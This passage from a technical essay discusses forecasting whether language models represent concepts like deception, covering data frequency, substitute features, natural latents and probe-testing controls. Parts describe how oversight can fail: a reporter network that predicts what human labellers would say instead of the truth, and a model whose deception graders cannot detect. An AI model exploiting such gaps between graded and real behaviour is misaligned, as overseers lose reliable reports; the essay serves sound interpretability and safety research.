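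In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can fail to learn facts that appear many times in its training data. They trained small language models on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost none of them after 512 billion tokens, although each one had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share exceeded 30%.

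Their explanation resembles the capacity rule. Storing one biography reduces loss a little each time that person comes up, so if the person comes up too rarely, using the capacity to predict web text reduces loss more. Storing each biography helps more when biographies make up a larger share of the data, and a larger model has capacity left over after learning the more valuable patterns in web text. Dropping some of the biographies while keeping the total number of biography tokens the same made each remaining person come up more often, and the model memorised more people in total.

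The same abrupt change appeared when Gu and colleagues mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so it isn't limited to memorised facts. They also found that the training time needed to learn the biographies was proportional to 1/share only while the share was above 40%. Below that, the time grew exponentially or faster as the share fell. The earlier estimate of about 25,000 steps for Chan and colleagues' models to compare countries at the lower density assumed this proportionality, so it could be much too low.

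A forecaster should therefore record both the expected number of cases and their share of the data. In a run of two trillion tokens, even concept B from the example would matter in two million cases. That is far above the thresholds for facts, but the comparison is rough because lies take many different forms, whereas texts about France and Paris use the same names.

### Estimating the loss a concept saves

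One way to measure a concept's value is to remove it from an existing model. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula for the smallest change to a set of activations (in squared distance) that stops any linear classifier from predicting the concept better than it could by guessing from label frequencies alone. The rise in loss after removing this information at every layer estimates *p* × *s* without separate estimates of the two.

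The test concept was part of speech, such as noun or verb. Erasing it from LLaMA-7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, the same procedure raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66 on that text, so the erasure must have damaged more than the model's representation of grammar. An older erasure method gave even larger increases in both models. Narrower concepts such as lying were not tested.

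Erasure can also overestimate a concept's value because the model has no chance to adapt after training. A model trained without part of speech, for example, could have learned other features that partly replace it. The forecast requires comparing models with and without the concept that have both made the best use of their other features.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe a method in *Conditional probing* that a forecaster could adapt for this subtraction. They train one probe on a baseline, such as the identity of each word, and another on the baseline together with the model's activations. The difference in performance measures what the activations add. Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of the activations alone can be misleading. If the activations encoded part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous, they would score below the baseline despite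 containing information it lacks. In the second contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, the simple subtraction gave 0.16 bits of information about part of speech and the conditional method gave 0.20.

To use this in a forecast, one could train two small next-token predictors on labelled text. One would receive easily computed features, such as the recent words and the topic, and the other would also receive the concept's label. The difference in their average loss would be the remainder in the table above. This estimate would probably be too high, because a large model can learn better substitutes than a small predictor. Nobody has tested how well such an estimate predicts what a large model represents.

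### Concept Energy

One can also examine which parts of the activations the loss is sensitive to during training, instead of removing a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) calls its measure *Concept Energy* and calculates it in four stages.

The forecast starts with a linear probe trained for the concept at one layer and one point in training. The probe's weights define the *concept subspace*, the small set of *k* directions that the probe uses to tell the classes apart.

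Next, they measure how the loss responds to the activations. For each prediction, the gradient *g* lists how fast the loss would change if each activation changed slightly. Multiplying *g* by its own transpose gives a square table of numbers, the gradient outer product, and averaging over many predictions gives a matrix *G*. This matrix records the directions in which small changes to the activations affect the loss most. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept subspace, then

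*π* = tr(*U*ᵀ*GU*) / tr(*G*)

is the share of the total squared gradient that lies within it. Here tr means the sum of the diagonal entries.

The share has to beat two baselines. In a layer with *d* dimensions, a random subspace of *k* directions would contain *k*/*d* of the squared gradient on average, so Wang and colleagues calculate

*E* = log₂(*π* / (*k*/*d*)).

An *E* of 1 means the concept subspace contains twice as much as a random one. The remaining correction is for probes that memorise which words go with which labels. Wang and colleagues train a control probe on the same text after giving each distinct word a random label, and calculate *E* for its subspace. Concept Energy is *E* for the real concept minus *E* for the control.

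Suppose a concept uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would contain 1% of the squared gradient. If the concept subspace contains 8%, its *E* is 3. If the control subspace contains 2%, its *E* is 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were word statistics, such as how common a token is. Four were grammatical, including part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards. The figures for Pythia-410M were 55% and 87%.

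They also compared the earliest clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in decodability. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-410M, the two coincided for part of speech. In Pythia-1B, they coincided for two grammatical concepts, and the peak came slightly later for part of speech. The result depends on which point in the Concept Energy curve is used. The highest peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 8 concepts in Pythia-410M and 7 in Pythia-1B. The point at which half of the positive Concept Energy had accumulated came first for only 4 concepts in each model.

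For concepts with discrete classes, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run, so measuring it that early might help predict what will become decodable. But all 12 concepts became more decodable during training, so the study doesn't show whether low Concept Energy predicts that a concept will stay missing from the model.

Concept Energy also differs from the loss a concept saves. A gradient shows how the loss responds to a tiny change, whereas importance is the effect of having or lacking the whole feature. Wang and colleagues also say that the measure should not be taken as evidence that a model uses a concept. It could help with step 3 by showing whether training is acting on a concept, but it gives no value for *s*.

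### Choosing reference concepts

The forecast uses the references in place of the threshold *t*, so it depends heavily on them. The safest references come from a model of similar size trained on a similar mixture. Gu and colleagues warn that results from small models may be a poor guide to what larger ones learn from rare data, since a small change in size can take a model from learning almost none of that data to learning most of it.

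References can mislead even within one model. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026), Yao, Li and colleagues gave made-up names to 500 concrete and 500 abstract concepts, then trained existing models on sentences about their properties (for "dog", these might include being able to run or having four legs). They tested 500 of the concepts with new sentence templates and measured learning by the increase in the model's score for the right completion. Under the same training regime, scores increased much more for some concepts than for others.

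The researchers also identified the circuits, or parts of the network, that produced the right completions for each concept. In GPT-2 Large, concepts with denser and more centralised circuits had improved more, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.45. Circuits with random structure showed almost no correlation. Circuit structure could help explain why some concepts improved more than others, but it can't replace a forecast, because researchers can find a model's circuits only after training it.

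A concept can also be harder to learn alongside similar ones. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on a concept together with the 100 most similar concepts, the model gave the right completion an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when they used the 100 least similar. The gap was smaller in LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 78.1% against 88.9%. Deception is close to several other concepts, including sarcasm, fiction and honest error, so a forecast could be too optimistic if its reference concept has few similar ones, as the name of a programming language does. Related knowledge sometimes helped when the model learned it first. For example, training on which categories things belong to made synonyms and antonyms easier to learn afterwards.

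These experiments use a model's answers to measure what it knows about a named thing, so they don't show whether "dog" has its own direction. To calibrate a forecast about whether a concept has its own direction, a forecaster needs reference concepts tested with the same method as the target. If that method is a sparse autoencoder, its size matters, because larger dictionaries recover less prevalent features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives this result for an idealised model of how features combine.

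### Adding post-training and writing the forecast down

Post-training needs its own estimate of how often the distinction matters. This is the share of training dialogues in which the preferred reply depends on the concept and substitutes would lead to a worse reply. Rewards and nats measure different things, so the forecaster can't add this estimate to the value from pretraining. It is more practical to use the estimate to adjust the probabilities, ideally by comparing reference concepts before and after post-training.

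Later training can also be a reason to lower a forecast. After Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on recent facts and then on unrelated biographies, it answered only 1.9% of questions about the facts correctly. Replaying a random tenth of the earlier material during the later training kept accuracy at 61%. In their main experiment, the model also tended to forget the most about the concepts it had learned most strongly. Wrong answers don't prove that the internal representation is gone, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that everything from pretraining survives.

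Besides the rule and the probabilities, the written forecast should name the model, the layers, the test for each grade and the score that counts as a pass. It should also give the estimates behind the probabilities, so that if the forecast fails, others can see whether the mistake was in the frequency, the loss saved or the choice of references. A single failure is weak evidence against a forecast of 70%, so the procedure needs tests on dozens of concepts, including some that it predicts the model will lack.

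No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure for a safety concept. *Safety Pretraining* measures how much harmful content the training data contain. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trains 1.7-billion-parameter models on different curricula and uses linear probes to compare how well their final layers separate safe from unsafe web text. The closest attempt is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which extends Merullo and colleagues' idea to toxicity and examines whether more toxic text in pretraining gives the model a cleaner linear representation of toxicity. It does not compare toxicity with reference concepts or fix probabilities in advance.

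## When the model learns a substitute for the human concept

A forecaster can show that some feature is worth representing by counting the cases where it would help and estimating how much it would reduce the loss. This doesn't show that the feature will be the human concept, because any other feature that sorts the training cases the same way would reduce the loss equally. A *substitute* is a feature that provides most of a concept's predictive benefit in training but sorts some cases differently. A forecaster who overlooks substitutes can mispredict what the model represents even if the counts and loss estimates are correct.

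The substitutes in this table are guesses, and nothing in the theory says which of them a given model will learn.

| Human concept | Possible substitute | Where they agree | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person | Violent or alarming wording | Threats, reports of assaults | A friendly message that persuades a diabetic to stop taking insulin |
| A lie | A false statement | A suspect's invented alibi | An honest mistake |
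| Deception by the model | A reply that graders would mark as deceptive | Claims that graders can check | A false claim about a file that graders can't open |
| What a user wants | What the user literally asks for | Most requests | A request to delete a folder whose name the user has mixed up |

### What a good substitute leaves to gain

Suppose a distinction decides which of two equally likely words comes next. A model with no relevant feature loses 1 bit on that word, and a model with the concept loses nothing. If a substitute agrees with the concept in 99% of cases, the model does best by giving a probability of 0.99 to the word the substitute indicates. Its average loss is then

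−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Learning the concept as well would save only those 0.08 bits. With 90% agreement it would save 0.47 bits, and with 99.9% about 0.01.

If the distinction matters once in 10,000 tokens, the concept alone saves 100 bits per million tokens and the substitute alone saves 92. Once the model has the substitute, adding the concept saves only 8 more. If a feature must save 20 bits per million tokens to be worth the capacity it uses, a model that has the substitute won't learn the concept. The order of learning matters because a model that learned the concept first would gain nothing by adding the substitute. Gradient descent tends to learn the more available feature first.

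If the human concept and its substitute never differ in the training data, learning the concept reduces the training loss no more than learning the substitute does, even with a larger network or a longer training run.

### Why learners might settle on the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect human concepts anyway. John Wentworth, who proposed it, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. These summaries usually have far fewer dimensions than what they summarise, and science could hardly work otherwise. In a container of gas, for example, you can predict a good deal about the gas at the other end from the temperature but almost nothing from a single molecule's path, because collisions soon scramble it. Any learner with limited capacity that has to predict the distant gas should therefore track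 temperature, whatever its design. If most human words stand for such summaries, a model trained on descriptions of the same world should learn them too.

The way people learn words supports this. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word.

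The hypothesis combines several claims that could fail separately. The world might allow short summaries, but different learners might choose different ones. Learners might draw on a common stock of summaries but use different parts of it, as people who have never seen snow have no use for a concept of snow. The stock might also be continuous, so that two learners could have concepts that are almost the same. Wentworth expects it to be discrete, which would leave much less room for such near-copies. Finally, the stock might not include a particular human concept. A forecast about the concept of deception depends on the stock including it, which general evidence of convergence doesn't establish.

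### When one learner's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell's paper proves a precise version of part of this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the states of two distant portions of gas. Each explains the observations with a *latent*, a variable that neither observes directly. A latent Λ can satisfy two conditions:

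- *Mediation*: given Λ, the two observations are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas approximately satisfies them, because each portion of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and the detailed states of distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

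Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate. They prove that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, either observation reveals it, so it is part of what the two observations share. Everything they share has to go through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. For the converse, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

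The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

A concept like lying does not easily meet the redundancy condition. In the story of Linda and David, one passage shows that David wants the job and another contains his lukewarm reference. A reader needs both to see the deception, so neither determines it alone. If later chapters contain a confession and a quarrel about it, each reveals the lie, and redundancy holds between them. In fiction, the theorem therefore supports a representation of discovered lies more strongly than one of undiscovered lies. This makes "a lie that is discovered"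 another possible substitute for the human concept.

The theorem also doesn't determine what form the concept takes in the model. Because Bob's latent can be *X*₁ itself, a model that only stored the text would satisfy it. Some functions are also practically impossible to compute from the variable that determines them, as in cryptography, so a linear probe might fail to decode even a natural concept. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason, close to efficient coding, to expect real systems to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited bandwidth between them should tend to use it.

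### Senses, goals and culture

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay from a fellowship in agent foundations, argues that learners converge on the same concepts almost entirely because they resemble one another. A system that sees through a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, however long it explores. A learner's goals also affect which concepts it forms. The essay imagines two agents that can flip the squares of a six-by-six grid between black and white. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around it. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "middle", although the grid is the same.

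In the game, the two scoring rules reward the same colour on exactly 18 of the 36 squares, so an agent that practised only on those squares could substitute one rule for the other and still get a perfect score.

In a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agrees that learners need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not that they need the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Weaker or narrower systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but broadly capable systems should converge, because reasoning without these abstractions takes vastly more computation or data. Wentworth adds that a failure to converge under different goals and constraints would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore testable, but a small model that lacks a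 concept is weak evidence against it.

Another commenter imagines both agents on the same board. Each has to predict the other's moves, so each needs both sets of concepts. Language models have a similar task, because most of their training text was written by people who use human concepts. Even a concept that reflects human instincts more than the structure of the world can help predict what people write. This is probably the best reason to expect language models to represent human concepts, and it applies much more to deception between characters than to a model's own deception.

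Culture is a harder problem because people themselves draw some distinctions differently. The same discussion contrasts the metre with distance. Other societies measured in cubits or stadia, but they all had the concept of distance. Similarly, people across cultures may share a core concept of deception but disagree about whether flattery or a misleading silence counts. A model could then learn the shared core and still classify the disputed cases differently from the people who check it.

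Definitions based on shared information also depend on which variables one uses to describe the world. If two particles are always close together, either both left or both right of a line, one can tell the side from either particle's position. But one can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles, and the gap may contain no information about the side. Defenders of these definitions reply that physical locality favours variables that each describe one place. For text, passages are an obvious choice, but, as Linda and David's story shows, different passages can give different answers.

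Critics have also complained that too few experiments have tested the theory, and *Natural Latents* adds none on trained networks. In related mathematical work, Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two deep linear networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data with stochastic gradient descent, learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training method. The proof also suggests at least six ways this agreement can break down. Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show that their representations match human concepts, because both could have learned the same substitute.

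### How models group familiar things

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well items fit their categories, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated robins, for example, as typical birds. For more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, the researchers recorded each item's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it, at the input and in later layers. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster.

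The clusters agreed with the human categories at about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Size made no systematic difference in English, but larger models matched the human categories better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues think smaller models are trained on too little text in those languages, which would fit a forecast based on frequency.

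The models matched people less well on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, then compared this with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models at the input layer, and it was generally weaker in the layers that separated the categories best. A model can thus tell birds from furniture without placing robins closer to "bird" than penguins are. A concept and its substitute are most likely to differ on atypical cases like penguins, white lies and half-truths. However, a low correlation doesn't show that a model lacks the information, which could lie along a direction that contributes little to the overall distance between embeddings.

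Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models compress. They scored each set of categories *C* for the items *X* by

ℒ = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category).

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Splitting eight animals into two groups of four gives 1 bit, while splitting them into groups of seven and one gives 0.54. The second term is the distortion, weighted by β, which was 1 in the comparison. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep less compact categories that support flexible reasoning.

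The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. K-means reduces the squared distances within clusters of a model's embeddings, and ℒ measures those same distances. With the same number of clusters, almost any categories made without looking at the embeddings would have higher distortion. Scoring one model's clusters on another model's embeddings would test this. If they did about as badly as the human categories, the gap between the human categories and the model's own clusters would reveal little about how people think. The matches with human categories don't have this problem, so they are more useful to a forecaster.

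Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B through training. Its agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved only slowly after that. Broad categories therefore appear early, but the study doesn't show whether or when a model learns to sort borderline cases as people do.

### Translating from the model's terms into ours

A model may have the right information but not organise it as people do. The Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 in its work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report the information it holds internally. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look normal, but the AI's internal state might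 still represent the theft.

Suppose developers train a *reporter*, an additional network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label the training examples after watching the footage. A reporter could fit these labels by translating the AI's state into human terms or by predicting what a person watching the footage would say. The two methods give the same answers except when the footage fools people, which is when developers most need the truth. A reporter that learns the second method has learned a substitute for the human concept, even if the AI itself represents the theft. A probe trained on human labels can fail in the same way.

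The translation is harder if the AI's *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, has no diamond in it. For example, the AI might track only the positions of atoms. Someone then has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond still being there, including strange ones that people have never had to classify. If "diamond" were a natural latent for both the AI and its developers, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would guarantee that a translation exists. As they point out, the AI and its developers would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

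### Listing substitutes before the test

A forecaster can prepare for this possibility by listing the concept's likely substitutes. The most obvious is the wording typical of the concept. Others include a broader concept, such as falsehood for lying, a narrower one, such as lies that are discovered, and whatever the labellers or graders can see. A general mechanism may also take the place of a specific concept, as when a model predicts what people will do by tracking beliefs of every kind. Some probes that researchers trained to detect truth turned out to detect something else, so the list should also include substitutes that could mislead a probe.

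Some features have no name and won't occur to anyone drawing up a list. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looks for such features by training a classifier on a yes-or-no question while making it sort the examples into subclasses that aren't specified in advance. Applied to BERT and ELMo, the method recovered familiar distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person, and some that the standard labels lacked, such as one between large and small numbers. A forecaster could apply the method to an earlier model trained on similar text and add the features it finds to the list.

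For each substitute, the forecaster then writes cases for all four combinations of the concept and the substitute being present or absent. If the concept is lying and the substitute is falsehood, the invented alibi is both a lie and false, and an ordinary true statement is neither. An honest mistake is false but not a lie. The fourth case is a lie that happens to be true. For example, a man tells his friend that the last train has gone when he believes it hasn't, but it has in fact gone.

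Natural text contains far more statements where lying and falsehood agree (false lies and honest true statements) than statements where they differ (honest mistakes and lies that happen to be true), so a test drawn from it can't separate the concept from the substitute. If the two agree in 99% of 1,000 statements, a classifier that detects only falsehood scores 99% as a lie detector. On 200 statements with 50 of each of the four kinds, it scores 50%.

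The forecaster should also consider what share of the training text consists of cases where the concept and the substitute differ. If that share is so small that learning the concept would improve the model's predictions too little beyond what the substitute achieves, the forecaster should predict the substitute. For example, the forecaster could predict a 60% chance that a probe trained on ordinary lies and true statements will classify most honest mistakes as lies.

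## Testing a forecast with probes

Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that we will be able to decode from a model's activations whether a character in a story is lying, and a 45% chance that the model will use the distinction. The easiest test is a linear probe, but most of the work is in ruling out other explanations for a high score. The score can come from a feature that correlates with lying, from the wording of the test cases, or from the probe's ability to memorise.

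### Building the cases

Short invented scenes are easier to control than natural text. In one such scene, Anna tells Ben whether there is milk in the fridge. Three things can vary independently: whether there is milk, whether Anna thinks there is, and whether she says there is. That makes eight versions, two for each combination of Anna lying or being honest and her claim being true or false. If Anna always said there was milk, a probe for lying could get every case right just by detecting that she believes there is none.

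The tester writes a few hundred scenes like this about different people and subjects, then divides them into three sets: one to train the probe, one to choose its settings and one for the final score. All eight versions of a scene have to stay in the same set, or the probe could score higher by recognising the scene. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which tests whether models represent the difference between human and AI writing, likewise keeps all texts derived from the same human original in the same group.

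The settings are the layer and the token position. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't represent whether Anna is lying until she has made her claim. This leaves the last token of her sentence and the tokens after it as candidates. The tester trains a probe for each layer and candidate position and keeps the one that does best on the second set. Its score on that set is too high to report, because the best of many probes scores well partly by chance. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four simpler classifiers, and warns that this favours the probe slightly even when the activations contain no signal.

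The final score also needs a margin of error. On 200 independent cases, a probe with chance accuracy (50%) scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. Versions of one scene aren't independent, so the tester should estimate the margin by resampling whole scenes.

### What each comparison excludes

*Control tasks* test whether memorisation by the probe could explain its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On a layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network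 probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labelling. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues measured decodability by selectivity instead of raw accuracy in their study of Concept Energy.

In the fridge scenes, a probe might memorise the characters. Suppose 40 speakers' names recur in the training and test scenes, and the control task labels each name "liar" or "honest" at random. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

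| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| Neural network | 89% | 81% | 8 points |

The linear probe's result is better evidence than the neural network probe's. The neural network probe is three points more accurate, but it learns arbitrary facts about names nearly as well as it detects lies.

The random labels in a control have to depend on whatever property the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a chain of reasoning could be successfully copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could use position to predict success. One control therefore gave each position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position.

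Low selectivity is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a probe is useless. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the activations contain nothing helpful for predicting the random labels, when they usually contain the identity of the word. The paper's own probe scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

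Comparing the model with an *untrained network* rules out structure that any network would pass on from its input. The tester trains the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on memorised words. One random network may be unusual, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 random networks and counts only the trained model's gain over the group.

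A *text-only classifier*, which uses the text but none of the activations, tests whether word counts are enough to detect a concept. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier came within 0.01–0.03 AUC of the activation probes for sycophancy in a Gemma model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), activations gave an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment and word counts gave 0.83, because counting words fails on phrases such as "not bad".

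Kazei subtracts the score of the strongest text-only classifier from the probe's score. When a small model can't answer a question, it may refuse or confidently make something up. Probes were better than text alone at predicting which it would do, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. The gain in predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was about three points or less, which is within the noise. If a text-only classifier matches the probe, the model may still represent the concept, but this comparison can't show that it does. The fridge scenes are designed so that a classifier using only word counts should score about 50%, so a higher score reveals a flaw in the scenes.

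*Transfer to data built another way* rules out reliance on cues found in only one dataset. The tester keeps the probe's weights fixed and applies it to, say, lies from novels and court transcripts. Laubrock trained probes to separate human from AI newspaper articles, then applied them to chat messages. For Gemma and Qwen models, the probes rated human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) linked its probe for false statements to several features, including one for place names, which helped because the false statements included "The Capital of France is Berlin". A probe that relies on the place-name feature may fail on false statements about other topics.

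### Removing and changing a direction

A probe that passes all of these comparisons shows that a concept is decodable. Laubrock found that probes could decode whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true almost perfectly in all six base models. But several of those models answered true-or-false questions about the statements poorly. Post-training improved the answers.

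To test use, the tester has to change the activations. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the list of activations, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

removes everything that lies along *w*, and

*h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*w*

pushes the activations along *w* by a fraction *c* of their own length. The forecast should specify which outputs will change. If the model uses the concept of lying, removing it should make the model worse at predicting that Ben feels betrayed when he opens the fridge, and pushing an honest scene towards lying should make that continuation more likely. Predictions about the colour of the fridge should stay the same. Random directions, removed or added in the same way, should have much less effect.

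A result is easy to overinterpret if the forecast doesn't specify the output. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the model's activations in the direction of refusal. When the push was 0.9 times the activations' usual length, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, typically with "As", but only 30% were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing the activations, produced about as many refusals. The direction controlled how the reply opened rather than the decision to refuse.

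The direction that best separates two classes may have little effect on the model's output. In Kazei's tests, a direction optimised to produce refusal openings needed smaller changes to the activations than the probe's direction did, and lay at a wide angle to it. A tester who gets no effect from the probe's direction should therefore try others, such as the difference between the two classes' average activations.

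### What the removal experiments found

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran the best-known early removal tests, using BERT. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. When they added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to 93%, so the missing labels could account for most of the drop in accuracy.

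A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information from BERT's final layer did not reduce the model's accuracy. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy.

The method often deleted too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that the method removed 765 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 15%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 5%, so the result was no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The paper then tested a gentler method that removed only one direction per label, 45 in all, based on the average activations for each label. Accuracy fell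 to 65%, compared with 94% after removing 45 random directions, which shows more convincingly that BERT does use parts of speech. The result for phrase boundaries is less vulnerable to this criticism, because accuracy did not fall even with a method prone to removing too much. However, that result applies only to the final layer. Removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy when it had to predict hidden words.

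### The five-stage method

In May 2026, Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, combined such tests into a sequence of five stages:

1. Write down what to look for and what would count as finding it.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on them to see whether they affect the output.
4. Repeat the tests on different wording and content.
5. Measure how well the features work as monitors, including the cost of errors.

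A written forecast already covers most of stage 1. Munigety tried all the stages on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder supplied the candidates. For each of 16 names, it had a feature that was far more active when that person was the recipient than the giver.

These features were only a small part of the model's record of who receives the book, though they had looked like all of it. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, was usually about 3.7, and deleting one feature lowered it by 0.67 on average. With 15 of them deleted, the model still chose correctly 98% of the time, so it evidently had other ways to reach the answer. A small effect from removing one direction can therefore mean that the model stores the concept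 in several places.

In Stage 4, Munigety reworded the sentences. The features were nearly as active as before and still detected their names perfectly by AUC, but deleting a feature lowered the model's preference by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 on the original wording. A feature can therefore remain a good monitor while becoming a poor way to change behaviour. Munigety also found that the most selective features tended to have the smallest effects, but this correlation (−0.56) comes from just ten features and could be chance. The model is tiny by current standards and the task uses one sentence template, so the sequence of tests is more useful to a forecaster than the numbers.

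### The audit of August 2026

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked four claims about representations in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and part of each claim held up.

| Claim | What survived | What did not | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models contain a linear map of the world | Probes recovered cities' latitude and longitude in all 17 models | Nothing failed | None found |
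| Larger models are easier to steer towards a concept | Steering worked at every size | The clear growth with size | Pushes of incomparable strength, one fixed layer and strength, and a crude measure of the effect |
| Neurons represent numbers on a steadily rising or falling scale | Every model had neurons closely tuned to magnitude | The single type of scale, since some neurons peaked at middle values | The usual way of selecting neurons could find only rising or falling ones |
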